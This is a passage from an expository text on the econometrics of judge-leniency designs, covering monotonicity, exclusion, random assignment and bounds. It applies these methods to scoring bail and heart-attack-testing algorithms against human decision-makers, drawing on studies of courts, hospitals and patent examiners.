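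Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers can still help, since it measures the effect of the decision. Suppose that on shifts that test a lot, doctors test 300 of every 1,000 high-risk patients, and 70 of the 1,000 die within a year. On shifts that test little, they test 100 of every 1,000, and 80 of the 1,000 die. The 200 extra tests prevented ten deaths, or one for every 20 tests. If low-risk patients die equally often on both kinds of shift, extra tests do more good in the high-risk group.

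### Testing for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked artery after 2.9% of visits, using either a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion, or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the heart's arteries. The study counts a test as positive if the patient then received a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or open-heart surgery, which happened after 14.6% of tests. Their algorithm predicted the chance of a positive result from 16,405 variables available when the patient arrived.

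Wasted tests were easy to find because test results are recorded. Among the fifth of tested patients the algorithm rated least risky, 1.1% of tests were positive, and testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved. In the riskiest fifth, 42.9% were positive and the cost was about $46,000. The average over all tests was about $90,000, which looks reasonable when the groups aren't separated.

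Patients who should have had a test and didn't are harder to identify. Doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the riskiest group. Taken at face value, the algorithm's predictions implied that testing the high-risk untested patients would produce 2,738 positive results, ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer regard this as implausible and attribute it to information that doctors had and the algorithm didn't use. Doctors often have an electrocardiogram (ECG), for example, which records the heart's electrical activity. Where ECGs were available, adding them lowered the predicted risk of all the riskiest untested patients. Filling in the missing test results with the algorithm's original predictions would therefore have greatly exaggerated the doctors' mistakes.

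Guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of a serious heart problem or death within 30 days exceeds 2%. The observed rate was 15.6% among the riskiest 0.15% of untested patients and 6.8% among the next 0.75%.

These patients were in danger, but their doctors might have known that and judged them too frail for treatment. To check, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at patients who hadn't had an ECG, a cheap, harmless test that doctors routinely order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. In the highest-risk quarter, 4.3% of the untested patients without an ECG had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. Doctors seem to have overlooked the danger in at least some of these cases.

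The leniency design provides more direct evidence. The nurses and other staff who first assess patients change from shift to shift, and some teams' patients get more tests than others'. Using 123,289 first visits, the researchers calculated, for each patient, the testing rate among the other patients on the same shift, and compared shifts at similar times of day, week and year. Patients on high- and low-testing shifts were alike in age, sex, race and income, and differed only very slightly in predicted risk.

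Among the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived on the lowest-testing ones, a fall of about a third. Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift had no detectable effect on deaths, so an analysis that ignored predicted risk would suggest that extra tests are useless.

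The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The estimate is only about twice its standard error, so the true effect could be much smaller. The shifts may also differ too little in how often they test to explain so many deaths. In one of the study's examples, a patient in the riskiest group who arrives on a Monday evening has a 19.9% chance of being tested on the highest-testing tenth of shifts and a 16.8% chance on the lowest. If three extra tests per hundred patients prevented 2.5 deaths, nearly every extra test would save a life. A separate statistical model of the shifts gives a much wider gap for high-risk patients, 32.3% against 5.8%, which would mean one life saved for about every ten extra tests. Chance may have inflated the estimate, or high-testing teams may also help very sick patients in other ways, which would violate the exclusion assumption.

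The estimated number of missing tests is just as uncertain. If only the riskiest fifth of patients would benefit, the hospital should add tests equal to 15.6% of those it already does. If every group for whom testing looks cost-effective would benefit, the figure is 99.5%. Both figures assume that testing rises only to the rate of the highest-testing shifts, because the data contain no evidence about patients whom no shift would test.

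Insurance records for 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients, most of them aged 65 or over, also showed both wasted and missing tests. Those records don't identify shifts, so the researchers couldn't repeat the natural experiment.

Doctors on the hospital's low-testing shifts were no better at choosing whom to test. They tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients and 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 3.0% and 32.3% on the highest-testing shifts, so testing was lower by roughly the same proportion in both groups. Telling doctors only to test less would therefore probably leave some high-risk patients without a test they need. In a cautious simulation where patients were chosen by predicted risk instead, the hospital did 47% fewer tests overall, and 29% of the remaining tests went to patients whom doctors currently leave untested. Trials would be needed to show whether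 doctors would choose this way after seeing the algorithm's scores.

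## Do experts rank cases in the same order?

The comparisons of recruiters and hospital shifts relied on monotonicity, the assumption that the lenient group's cases are the strict group's cases plus some extra ones. That assumption fails if experts rank cases differently.

### One ranking and many cutoffs

The economist Edward Vytlacil showed in 2002 that monotonicity amounts to assuming that all decision-makers rank cases in the same order and differ only in where they set the cutoff. For bail, let U be a defendant's place in the ranking, from 0 for the first person any judge would release to 1 for the last, and let p be a judge's release rate. The judge then releases the defendant if

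U ≤ p.

Under monotonicity, each judge releases everyone whom stricter judges release, plus a few more. We can therefore rank defendants by the release rate of the strictest judge who would release them. Each judge's decisions then follow from this ranking and a cutoff. The ranking doesn't have to be a good one, since monotonicity would hold even if all the judges ranked defendants by height.

Under monotonicity, two judges with the same release rate have the same cutoff, so they make the same decision in every case. If an AI and a judge both release 80% of defendants and fewer of those the AI releases offend, the AI must be releasing different people. In the opening example of 1,000 defendants, the AI and the judges each released 100 people whom the other would have jailed. An AI that does better than a human at the same approval rate therefore violates monotonicity if we count it as another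 decision-maker.

That is consistent, because the instrument is the assignment of cases to humans, and the standard estimate needs monotonicity only among them. All the judges could share one poor ranking while the AI has a better one. But if software can rank defendants better than a judge does, it is hard to argue that all judges rank them equally well. Monotonicity is even harder to defend when judges see an AI's recommendations and only some judges follow them.

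### Different criteria and different skill

Experts may disagree about which factors matter. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that patent examiners assess whether an invention is useful, new and non-obvious, and probably weigh these qualities differently. De Chaisemartin (2017), in *Tolerating defiance?*, gives the example of a judge who considers only the severity of the offence and another who is gentler with poor defendants and harsher with well-off ones. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 defendants are poor. The first judge releases 70% of each group, or 700 people. The second releases 90% of the poor and 50% of the well-off, or 780 people. The second judge is more lenient overall but jails at least 60 well-off defendants whom the first would release.

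Experts with identical aims can also differ in skill. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu studied this in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), using chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Patients there get a radiologist more or less at random. The researchers counted a case as missed if a patient went home without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within days. A patient's chance of a diagnosis was 8.9% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates and 12.3% with one at the 90th. The chance of a miss was 0.2% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates and 1.8% with one at the 90th.

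If all radiologists ranked the images in the same order, those who diagnosed more patients with pneumonia would miss no more cases than the others, since they would catch every case the others caught. But radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. Chan and colleagues attribute this to less accurate radiologists diagnosing more people to be safe, because they know they might overlook pneumonia and consider that worse than a false alarm. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that skill accounts for about 40% of the variation in leniency among these radiologists.

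Among these radiologists, a high diagnosis rate partly reflects poor ranking of cases, though a researcher using a leniency design might attribute it only to a low cutoff.

### How defiers can reverse a result

Two emergency doctors each see 10,000 comparable patients and decide whom to test for a heart attack. The more skilled doctor tests 1,000 and the less skilled one tests 1,400. They agree about most patients, and the table shows those they disagree about.

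| | Patients | Lives that testing saves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliers, tested only by the less skilled doctor | 700 | 14 |
| Defiers, tested only by the more skilled doctor | 300 | 30 |
| Difference | 400 | −16 |

Testing saves 2% of the compliers and 10% of the defiers, and it harms nobody. But the less skilled doctor orders 400 more tests and has 16 more deaths. The standard instrument estimate divides one by the other:

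(0.07 × 2% − 0.03 × 10%) / (0.07 − 0.03) = −4%.

A researcher who assumed monotonicity would conclude that testing kills one patient in 25, and might then recommend an AI because it orders fewer tests.

The reversal happens only if defiers gain far more than compliers, because defiers don't bias the estimate when the effect is the same for everyone. Replies to the criticism of monotonicity mostly build on this point, accepting that defiers exist but arguing that they rarely bias the estimate this much.

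### Defiers on average

With many judges, a defendant can be a defier for one pair of judges and a complier for several others. *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2023) uses this to weaken the monotonicity assumption to "average monotonicity". As Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues put it more simply, the judges who would release a given defendant must be more lenient, on average, than the judges who would not.

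Suppose five judges with equal caseloads release 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% of defendants. The judges at 65%, 75% and 80% would release a particular defendant, but those at 60% and 70% would not. This breaks strict monotonicity, because the 70% judge would refuse someone the 65% judge would release. Average monotonicity still holds, because the three judges who would release the defendant have an average release rate of 73.3%, above the 65% average of the two who would not.

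The condition works because the standard estimate gives each defendant a weight of

(covariance, across judges, of leniency and the decision on this defendant) / (variance of leniency across judges).

These weights average 1 over all defendants. The defendant above has a weight of 4, and a defendant whom only the two strictest judges would release has a weight of −6. Average monotonicity rules out negative weights, which make sign reversals possible. With only two experts, it is the same as the original assumption, so it wouldn't help with the two doctors.

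Positive weights make the estimate a genuine average of effects, though still not the equal count of defendants that scoring an AI requires.

### Compliers who cancel out defiers

De Chaisemartin's alternative does work for two decision-makers. It assumes that some subgroup of the compliers is as large as the group of defiers and has the same average effect. The subgroup and the defiers then cancel out, and the estimate is the average effect for the remaining compliers.

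The example of the two doctors has no such subgroup. It would have to contain 300 compliers among whom testing saves 30 lives, but testing saves only 14 of all 700 compliers. If testing instead saved 3% of the defiers, or nine lives, the researcher could in principle set aside 300 compliers who account for nine of the 14 lives saved. Testing would then save five of the remaining 400 compliers, or 1.25%, which would equal the estimate.

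Nobody can check the condition directly, so de Chaisemartin derives simpler ones that imply it. It holds, for example, if compliers outnumber defiers among people with the same size of effect. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is also enough that the effect on defiers has the same sign as the estimate. Maestas, Mullen and Strand estimated a negative effect of disability insurance on work. Standard theory implies that extra income can only discourage work, so the effect on defiers was probably negative too.

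The condition is easy to meet in bail. Release can't reduce pretrial misconduct, since someone in jail can't commit it. With two judges, a suitable subgroup of compliers exists whenever the estimated misconduct rate is between 0% and 100%, because the compliers then include enough offenders and enough non-offenders to match the defiers. The estimate is therefore the true misconduct rate of some group, but nobody can identify its members. De Chaisemartin shows that researchers can estimate the group's average age or sex under a slightly stronger condition. Even so, they can't tell from the estimate whether the particular people an AI would pick out are safe.

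### Judges who vote on the same case

In leniency designs, only one expert decides each case, so researchers can't see how often experts' rankings conflict. In appeal courts, several judges vote on each case, and Sigstad (2026), in *Monotonicity among Judges*, used these votes to count the violations. The data cover over 2,900 cases in five legal settings in Norway, Brazil and the United States, according to *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026), BI Norwegian Business School's plain summary of the research. The table covers three of the courts.

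| | São Paulo Appeal Court | Brazilian Superior Court | US Supreme Court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 1,306 | 76 | 1,516 |
| Judges on each panel | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Cases violating monotonicity | 35% | 49% | 42% |
| Cases violating average monotonicity | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Sum of negative weights | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Strict monotonicity fails often, but usually for only a few pairs of judges. In a São Paulo case with a violation, about two of the ten pairs of judges voted against their usual order. In such a case at the US Supreme Court, about three of 36 pairs did. Because the violations involve so few pairs, average monotonicity still holds in most cases.

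The last row allows a calculation of the bias. If the effect of prison is 0.30 for most defendants and 0.60 for those with negative weights, the São Paulo estimate would be

1.09 × 0.30 − 0.09 × 0.60 = 0.273,

an error of less than a tenth. For defiers to bring the estimate down to zero, their effect would have to be about 12 times as large as everyone else's.

Comparing only the strictest and most lenient judges on a panel is safer than comparing the most lenient judge with all the others. Sigstad found that the most lenient judge voted for the harsher outcome, and the strictest against it, in 4.3% of São Paulo cases and 1.1% of US Supreme Court cases. When the most lenient judge was compared with all the others, such reversals occurred in 26% of São Paulo cases and 7% of Supreme Court cases.

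This is the best evidence that leniency designs can tolerate defiers, and it is fairly persuasive for average effects in courts. BI Norwegian Business School calls it a "green light" for using random assignment to judges in policy research, which seems too broad. Judges on a panel influence each other. On São Paulo's three-judge panels, pairs of judges disagreed in only 0.6% of cases, although their first votes imply a rate of at least 7%. Sigstad's rates carry over to judges who sit alone only if this influence suppresses both kinds of disagreement equally. The panels also work from one shared case, whereas bail judges and radiologists make quick decisions alone, and the X-ray study found large differences in skill. If a skilled minority catches the patients who would gain most from a test, the effect on defiers could well be several times the effect on compliers.

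### Testing for a shared ranking

Most studies have no panels, so researchers have to look for signs of defiers in ordinary records. One long-standing check is whether judges who are strict about drug cases are also strict about violent crime. This check can't detect disagreements within a type of case.

Frandsen and colleagues test the equal-leniency argument that if two judges with the same release rate make identical decisions, their defendants' average outcomes must match. If the judges rank defendants in the same order but one has a release rate 2 percentage points higher, they disagree about only 2% of defendants, so the share who offend can differ by at most 2 percentage points. The working-paper version of *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* therefore requires average outcomes to follow a continuous line with a limited slope as leniency rises.

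The test can miss a violation when caseloads are small. Two judges in an earlier example both released 80%, with misconduct rates of 13% and 15%. Each would need to hear about 3,000 cases for the gap in offenders to reach twice its standard error. The test also can't detect judges who release different people with equal average risk. It checks all the design's assumptions together, so a rejection may mean that the judges affect outcomes in some other way or that the assignment wasn't random. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that the test's theory doesn't cover settings with very many decision-makers, and that it tests strict monotonicity although average monotonicity would be enough.

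*A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses more of the information in the records. If a lenient judge releases everyone whom a strict judge releases, the lenient judge must release at least as many offenders and at least as many non-offenders. The same must hold for any other range of outcomes. Among jailed defendants, the counts must fall or stay the same as leniency rises.

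For example, one judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 104 of those released offend. Another releases 820 of a comparable 1,000, and 98 offend. If the judges ranked defendants in the same order, the second would release everyone the first would, plus 20 more, so at least 104 would offend. The judges therefore don't share a ranking, if these figures are free of chance error. The equal-leniency test could miss this, because the share of all defendants who offend differs by 0.6 points and release rates differ by 2, which is within the permitted slope.

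Coulibaly and colleagues applied their test to court data from a 2018 study by Stevenson, and it rejected the design's assumptions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. They call the test "sharp" because it looks for every violation that could show up in the records. If the data satisfy all its conditions, decisions with a shared ranking could have produced the same records. The real judges may still have had different rankings, but no test of these records could detect that. The test assumes random assignment, and a rejection could come from conflicting rankings or from other effects that judges have on defendants. For instance, some sentences include fines or community service, which may affect defendants later.

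Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues propose a check of average monotonicity that uses UJIVE, the estimator that leaves out each case's own decision. They replace the outcome with

(a yes-or-no feature of the firm) × (whether it got the patent),

and the estimate is then the share of compliers who have that feature. In the earlier patent example, the lenient examiner's 200 extra grants included 20 more firms with venture capital, or 10%. If the lenient examiner had instead granted patents to ten fewer such firms, the share would be −5%, which is impossible. An estimate clearly below 0 or above 1 therefore indicates that some firms are defiers on average, provided that the other assumptions hold. The check works with many examiners and many controls, but it detects only gross violations, where defiers are both numerous and very different from compliers. A failure is correspondingly serious, because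 those are the conditions in which an estimate can have the wrong sign.

Sigstad measured how much some of the tests miss. He treated each vote on a panel as a separate decision on a randomly assigned case, ignoring that the judges had seen the same cases, and ran the subgroup tests and the equal-leniency test. The equal-leniency test needs outcomes, so he invented some that made the violations as harmful as possible, with an effect of 1 for cases that obeyed monotonicity and −1 for cases that violated it. Although 35% of the São Paulo cases and 42% of the Supreme Court cases violated monotonicity, the only test that rejected it was a version of the equal-leniency test that pools different panels and can reject monotonicity even when it holds. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that experts rank cases in the same order.

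### What can be learned without the assumption

The methods for scoring an AI differ in how much they depend on a shared ranking.

| Method | What it needs from the experts |
| --- | --- |
| Standard instrument estimate | A shared ranking, or a weaker condition such as average monotonicity |
| Close cases within bands of the AI's score | The same, within each band |
| Contraction | No special skill among lenient judges in choosing whom to jail |
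| Extrapolation to full release | A trend in misconduct that continues up to a release rate of 100% |
| Bounds from random assignment | Nothing about rankings |

Contraction and extrapolation both allow judges with the same release rate to release different people. Angelova and colleagues see this as an important advantage of extrapolation, because monotonicity in bail would in effect require all judges to predict misconduct equally well. Researchers who assumed this could not then ask which judges beat the algorithm.

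Bounds don't require monotonicity, and assuming it often doesn't narrow them. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025) prove that it doesn't help when the outcome of one of the two decisions is already known, as in bail, where jail rules out misconduct. In the earlier example with three judges, the most lenient judge's records put the group's average risk between 14.4% and 24.4%. Under monotonicity, the other two judges released nobody whom the lenient judge jailed, so their records contain no information about the 100 people with missing outcomes. If a stricter judge's records did narrow the range, that judge must have released someone whom the lenient one jailed, and monotonicity would be false. Kolesár and colleagues call the debate over monotonicity in such settings "somewhat of a red herring". In the heart attack study, neither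 outcome is known in advance, so the assumption could still help.

They also made the bounds practical to compute. With 30 judges, each defendant has over a billion possible patterns of yes and no decisions. But no two judges decide the same case, so the researchers could work with one judge at a time, and the calculation grows only in proportion to the number of judges.

One study used summary data on New York bail judges to calculate bounds on what would happen if the city released everyone. Assuming only random assignment and exclusion, it found that the people judges now jail would offend more often than those they now release. Extrapolation implied the opposite in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied. The New York bounds also supported the earlier finding by Arnold and colleagues that release decisions disadvantage Black defendants.

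The bounds were uninformative for a different policy, which would make the strictest 90% of judges match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. The extra defendants these judges release might all be people whom no judge releases now, and nobody knows how such people would behave if released. To get an informative answer, Kolesár and colleagues had to assume a limit on how often the two groups of judges disagree, which they took from Sigstad's panels. A similar analysis of prosecutors in Massachusetts gave an exact answer for one way of dropping more minor cases: reassigning them to the most lenient prosecutors would probably reduce crime. Ordering the other prosecutors to drop as many cases might have the same effect, but showing this required assuming either implausibly high agreement between prosecutors or a limit on how much the effect of dropping a case differs between defendants.

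An AI that decides alone avoids the difficulty with the quota, because a researcher can see exactly whom it would release. The difficulty returns if judges receive the AI's recommendations but still make the final decision.

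## Does the choice of expert affect outcomes only through the decision?

Bounds don't require judges to rank defendants in the same order, but like the other methods they rely on exclusion and random assignment. Exclusion fails if a defendant would behave differently depending on which judge granted the release, for example because one judge also orders weekly meetings with a supervision officer.

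### Is exclusion true by definition?

Chen and colleagues argue that exclusion "automatically holds" under selective labels. The record contains either Y\* or a blank, depending on the decision D, so once D and Y\* are known, the judge's identity gives no further information about what is recorded.

This is correct, but only because Y\* makes no reference to a judge. Let Y\*(j) be what a defendant would do if judge j released them. With J judges, the assumption that matters is

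Y\*(1) = Y\*(2) = … = Y\*(J),

and assigning cases by rota does nothing to make it true. One could instead define Y\* as the defendant's behaviour under whatever conditions the assigned judge would set. Exclusion would then hold, but Y\* would depend on the assignment, and Chen and colleagues also need Y\* to be independent of who decides. Their definition therefore moves the problem to another assumption. Coulibaly and colleagues, who define outcomes separately for each judge, treat exclusion as questionable.

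"Release" usually covers several different decisions. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges had set non-monetary conditions at the first hearing for 52% of the defendants who were later released, and money bail for 37%. In the main bail court of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, 15% of bail orders released the defendant on a promise to return, 29% required an electronic ankle monitor and 55% required a deposit (Rivera 2022, *Release, Detain, or Surveil?*). Detention also varies. Rivera counts defendants as detained if they are still in jail after seven days, but 30% of those defendants got out before their case ended.

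Some conditions don't fit on a scale from strict to lenient. *The Role of Mandated Mental Health Treatment in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) avoids the word "leniency" because it is unclear whether a judge who orders treatment is being lenient or strict.

### When strict judges also supervise more

In the earlier example, three judges released 70%, 80% and 90% of a low-scoring group. Suppose that supervision lowers a released defendant's chance of offending by 5 percentage points, and that stricter judges order more of it.

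| | Released | Supervised, of those released | Would offend without supervision | Recorded misconduct rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict judge | 70% | 40% | 12% | 10% |
| Middle judge | 80% | 20% | 14% | 13% |
| Lenient judge | 90% | 0% | 16% | 16% |

The recorded rates now lie on a steeper line, which reaches 19% at full release instead of 18%, although the defendants are the same. No court could produce that 19%, because extending the trend in supervision to full release gives a supervised share of −20%. If the court supervised a fifth of the people the algorithm released, their true misconduct rate would be 17%. The algorithm would appear only to match the fourth judge in that example, whose rate was 19%, although its true rate would be lower.

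The estimate for close cases changes more. Per 1,000 people, 70 of those released by the strict judge offend and 144 of those released by the lenient judge do, so the 200 extra releases seem to have a misconduct rate of 37%. The true figure without supervision is 30%. The error is

(difference in the share of all defendants supervised × effect of supervision) / difference in release rates = (0.28 × 0.05) / 0.20 = 0.07.

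Dividing by a small difference in release rates turns a modest effect of supervision into a large error.

The error has the opposite sign if lenient judges supervise more, which is plausible because a judge may be more willing to release someone who can be supervised. If the strict judge supervises nobody and the lenient judge supervises 40%, the recorded rates are 12%, 13% and 14%, and the line reaches 15%. That rate is correct only for a court that supervises 60% of the people it releases, so an algorithm that released people without supervision would look safer than it is.

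Angelova and colleagues found that the judges they classed as high-skill were 12.8 percentage points more likely than the low-skill judges to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to set drug or alcohol conditions. The low-skill judges were 9.9 points more likely to set money bail. Some of the high-skill judges' advantage, though probably a small part, may therefore come from the conditions they set rather than from choosing the right people to release. Even if supervision lowered misconduct by 10 points, the difference in its use would explain only about 1.3 points of the 5-point gap between the groups. High-skill judges were also spread evenly across release rates, so their extra supervision probably didn't change the line's slope much.

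### Do release conditions change behaviour?

If release conditions don't affect defendants' behaviour, differences in how judges use them don't bias the test. The best evidence that conditions have no effect comes from Philadelphia, where prosecutors stopped asking for cash bail for 25 types of offence in February 2018. Ouss and Stevenson (2022), in *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, compared defendants charged with these offences to other defendants, before and after the change. The share released without financial or supervisory conditions rose by 11 percentage points, while the share detained didn't change. Missed court dates and new crimes didn't detectably increase, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even small increases. Angelova and colleagues cite this result to justify treating bail as a choice between release and detention.

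But most of the affected defendants would otherwise have paid a deposit of $500 or less, or agreed to supervision or to owe money if they missed court, so the study provides little evidence about more demanding conditions. Rivera found that, compared with plain release, electronic monitoring reduced missed court dates but led to more new cases for breaking the monitoring rules. If a researcher counts every new case as misconduct, a judge who uses ankle monitors could seem to have released more dangerous people. Monitoring also makes ordinary crimes easier to detect, so the recorded rate can rise even if behaviour improves.

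Exclusion is therefore a reasonable approximation where judges differ mainly in how often they set low cash bail, but a less safe one where they differ in their use of ankle monitors.

A judge's manner or speed could also affect outcomes. Mueller-Smith (2015), in *The Criminal and Labor Market Impacts of Incarceration*, points out that court data almost never record how a judge speaks to a defendant. A judge's manner or speed would bias the results only if it affected later behaviour and differed between strict and lenient judges. It seems unlikely to matter much in Philadelphia, where bail hearings take place by video, last a minute or two and are run by magistrates who have no further role in the case. The concern is greater in trial courts. In Harris County, Texas, which Mueller-Smith studied, each courtroom has its own team of three prosecutors, so a defendant assigned to a different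 judge also faces different prosecutors.

Speed is easier to check because offices usually record it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest using the months a patent application spends under review as the outcome in the usual instrumental-variable estimate. If lenient examiners are also faster, the effect attributed to patents may partly come from the shorter wait.

### Decisions with several parts

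Courts can differ as much in their other penalties as in the one a researcher is studying. Mueller-Smith tested this with more than two million criminal cases in Harris County, using F statistics that would be about 1 if courts differed only by chance. For felonies, the statistic was 14.8 for jail or prison sentences, 18.8 for probation and 24.5 for fines. If courts that imprison more people also impose more fines, comparing strict and lenient courts measures the combined effect of both penalties. Mueller-Smith calls this omitted treatment bias.

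Researchers can address this by treating each recorded part of the sentence as a separate decision and using the assignment of courts as an instrument for all of them. They predict each defendant's fine and probation from the assigned court, then control for these predictions when estimating the effect of prison. Mueller-Smith found that ignoring the other penalties exaggerated how much imprisonment reduces later employment and increases later offending.

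Adding supervision as a control wouldn't work in the three-judge example. Each 10-point rise in the release rate comes with a 20-point fall in supervision, so an analyst can't separate their effects. The control can work only if some judges are strict but seldom order supervision, or lenient but order it often.

It also needs assumptions about how judges choose between the options. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 defendants and each jail 200. The first supervises 200 and releases 600 without supervision, and the second supervises 300 and releases 500. The judges jail the same number of people, but they may not jail the same people. The second might supervise 60 people whom the first would release and 40 whom the first would jail, and then jail 40 others whom the first would release. Comparing the judges' outcomes would then include the effects of moving people into and out of jail. If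 jail and supervision each have the same effect on everyone, these moves cancel out, and the comparison gives the effect of supervising 100 people who would otherwise go free. The moves don't cancel out if the 40 newly jailed people are more dangerous than the 40 who are supervised instead of jailed.

Humphries, Ouss and colleagues (2024), in *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism*, analysed this problem for felony cases in Virginia that could end in dismissal, conviction without jail or prison, or incarceration. They show that controlling for judges' incarceration rates isolates the effect of conviction if judges place all defendants on a single scale and divide it at two cutoffs. Their data did not fit that model, so they derived a formula for the likely bias and also tried a method based on a more flexible model of judges' choices. Both approaches supported the conclusion that conviction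 without incarceration increases later contact with the courts, although the second gave smaller and less precise estimates.

Bhuller and Sigstad found more general conditions for estimates with several treatments. *Interacting Treatments with Endogenous Takeup* (2023) summarises them as "average conditional monotonicity" and "no cross effects". "No cross effects" means roughly that, among judges equally likely to jail people, a judge's tendency to supervise must not affect who goes to jail. The example violates this condition because 40 people are swapped into jail. *Potential weights and implicit causal designs in linear regression* (2024) gives a counterexample to another of Bhuller and Sigstad's results.

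How much this matters depends on the decision being studied. *Conviction Incarceration and Policy*, a study of misdemeanour defendants, concludes that using judges as an instrument for conviction would greatly exaggerate how much crime conviction causes. It found only small violations of exclusion and monotonicity when judges were used as an instrument for incarceration.

Ideally, researchers evaluating a bail algorithm would treat release without conditions, supervised release and detention as separate options, and specify which the algorithm would choose. In practice, they often evaluate existing algorithms only on whether to release the defendant. The estimated misconduct rates then depend on an unstated mix of release conditions.

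### How random is the assignment?

Courts assign cases in different ways, some closer to a lottery than others. Harris County drew courtrooms from a bingo machine until the late 1990s and now uses a computer. Court clerks in Virginia told Humphries and colleagues that they draw coloured stickers from a can, follow a rota, use odd and even case numbers, or choose a judge who is available. Choosing an available judge is the least reassuring of these methods, because a judge might be free for reasons connected with the cases. Humphries and colleagues found similar results whichever procedures they included.

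Researchers have to remove cases that aren't randomly assigned. In Harris County, people already on probation return to the court that sentenced them, and capital cases follow separate rules, so Mueller-Smith dropped both types of case. If a strict court puts fewer people on probation, fewer repeat defendants return to it, and its caseload differs from other courts' for reasons other than chance.

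When experts work on a rota, as in Philadelphia's bail hearings, comparisons between them must also control for time. Cook County's main bail court takes minor cases from elsewhere at weekends and on holidays, so its mix of cases changes. The usual adjustment, which Angelova and colleagues use, assumes that a shift raises or lowers every judge's release rate by the same amount. It can mislead if some judges are stricter only at night.

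Balance tests check whether judges' caseloads are similar on features fixed before assignment. In Harris County, most of the F statistics for defendants' features were between 1 and 1.4. Some were high enough to reject perfect balance, but with so many cases even trivial differences can be statistically significant. Judges differed far more in their sentencing than in their defendants' features.

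In smaller samples, a balance test can miss differences that matter. If half of defendants have some feature and each judge has 100 cases, the difference between two judges in the share of defendants with that feature has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Testing all judges together is more sensitive, but an insignificant result doesn't prove balance. In the patent data, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues estimated the imbalance in venture funding at −2.4 points, with a standard error of 3.5, so an imbalance of 9 points is still possible.

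No balance test can detect differences in features that the files don't contain. Suppose a clerk sends defendants who seem agitated to a particular judge. Their ages, charges and criminal records could still match everyone else's. If this made one judge's caseload 1 percentage point riskier than another's, and the two judges' release rates differed by 10 points, the estimated risk of close cases could be wrong by up to 10 points. Knowing who assigns the cases, and whether that person can see the defendant or the file, is therefore at least as important as passing a balance test.

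A common balance test regresses defendants' features on each judge's estimated leniency, but this can produce spurious correlations when there are many judges and controls. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend using the same UJIVE estimator for the balance test as for the main result.

### When cases arrive together

In Cook County's main bail court, one judge hears every case on a given day, and only seven judges worked there regularly during Rivera's study. A day with 50 cases is therefore one random assignment. Other events that day, such as a police operation that brought in unusually risky defendants, could affect all the cases the judge heard. Treating those cases as independent would make the estimate look too precise.

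Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend clustering standard errors at the level of assignment, which allows for any correlation between cases assigned together. That means clustering by day if the court assigns judges by day, by shift if it assigns them by shift, and not at all if a lottery assigns each case separately. This reasoning never justifies clustering by judge, although some studies do it. Clustering more broadly as a precaution can make the results look less certain than they are.

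Clustering also affects the estimate itself, which is why UJIVE has to leave out whole batches. *Multidimensional clustering in judge designs* (2024) re-analysed two published studies, including one on electronic monitoring by Di Tella and Schargrodsky. Their leniency measure left out only the individual concerned, and the results changed after accounting for other links between cases.

### If an AI decided every case

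Comparing judges shows what happens when one defendant gets a different judge and the rest of the system stays the same. Replacing every judge with an AI would change the system too. There is some evidence on a change of this kind from Kentucky, which between 2013 and 2017 phased in a rule that automatically released people arrested for certain minor offences if they had low risk scores, without a judge seeing the case. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) compares eligible and ineligible defendants in the same county before and after the rule took effect.

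The rule raised the share of eligible defendants released without financial conditions by 50 percentage points and reduced their total time in jail by over 40%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. For every additional missed appearance, defendants as a group spent 26 fewer days in jail.

These results are less favourable than those from Philadelphia, where a much smaller change had no detectable effect on misconduct. Albright concludes that estimates from modest reforms may not apply to larger ones, and that estimates from comparing judges may not either. A new policy may be more lenient than every judge, and people may respond differently to a general policy than to one judge. But part of the difference between the Kentucky and Philadelphia results arises simply because Kentucky's rule got people out of jail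 sooner, which gave them more opportunity to miss court.

Jail capacity can also limit what a policy does. In Texas, a shortage of prison places held down the imprisonment rate in the late 1980s, and the rate rose quickly after the state built more prisons in the early 1990s. An AI that kept the release rate unchanged would largely avoid capacity problems. If it released many more people, the court would need more supervision officers or would have to supervise a smaller share of those released, and the misconduct rates estimated under the old conditions might no longer apply.

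People might also commit more or fewer crimes if they expected different treatment after arrest. Judge comparisons can't measure this, because assignment happens after the arrest and everyone in the city faces the same set of judges. Mueller-Smith could therefore only calculate how much crime a prison term would have to deter to be worthwhile. A one-year term for a close case cost society at least $56,200, so it would have to prevent at least 2.2 assaults or 62 thefts by other people. A published release rule could weaken deterrence more than a lenient judge does, because offenders could look up the rule but can't choose their judge. The Kentucky study doesn't settle this, because it also follows people only after arrest.

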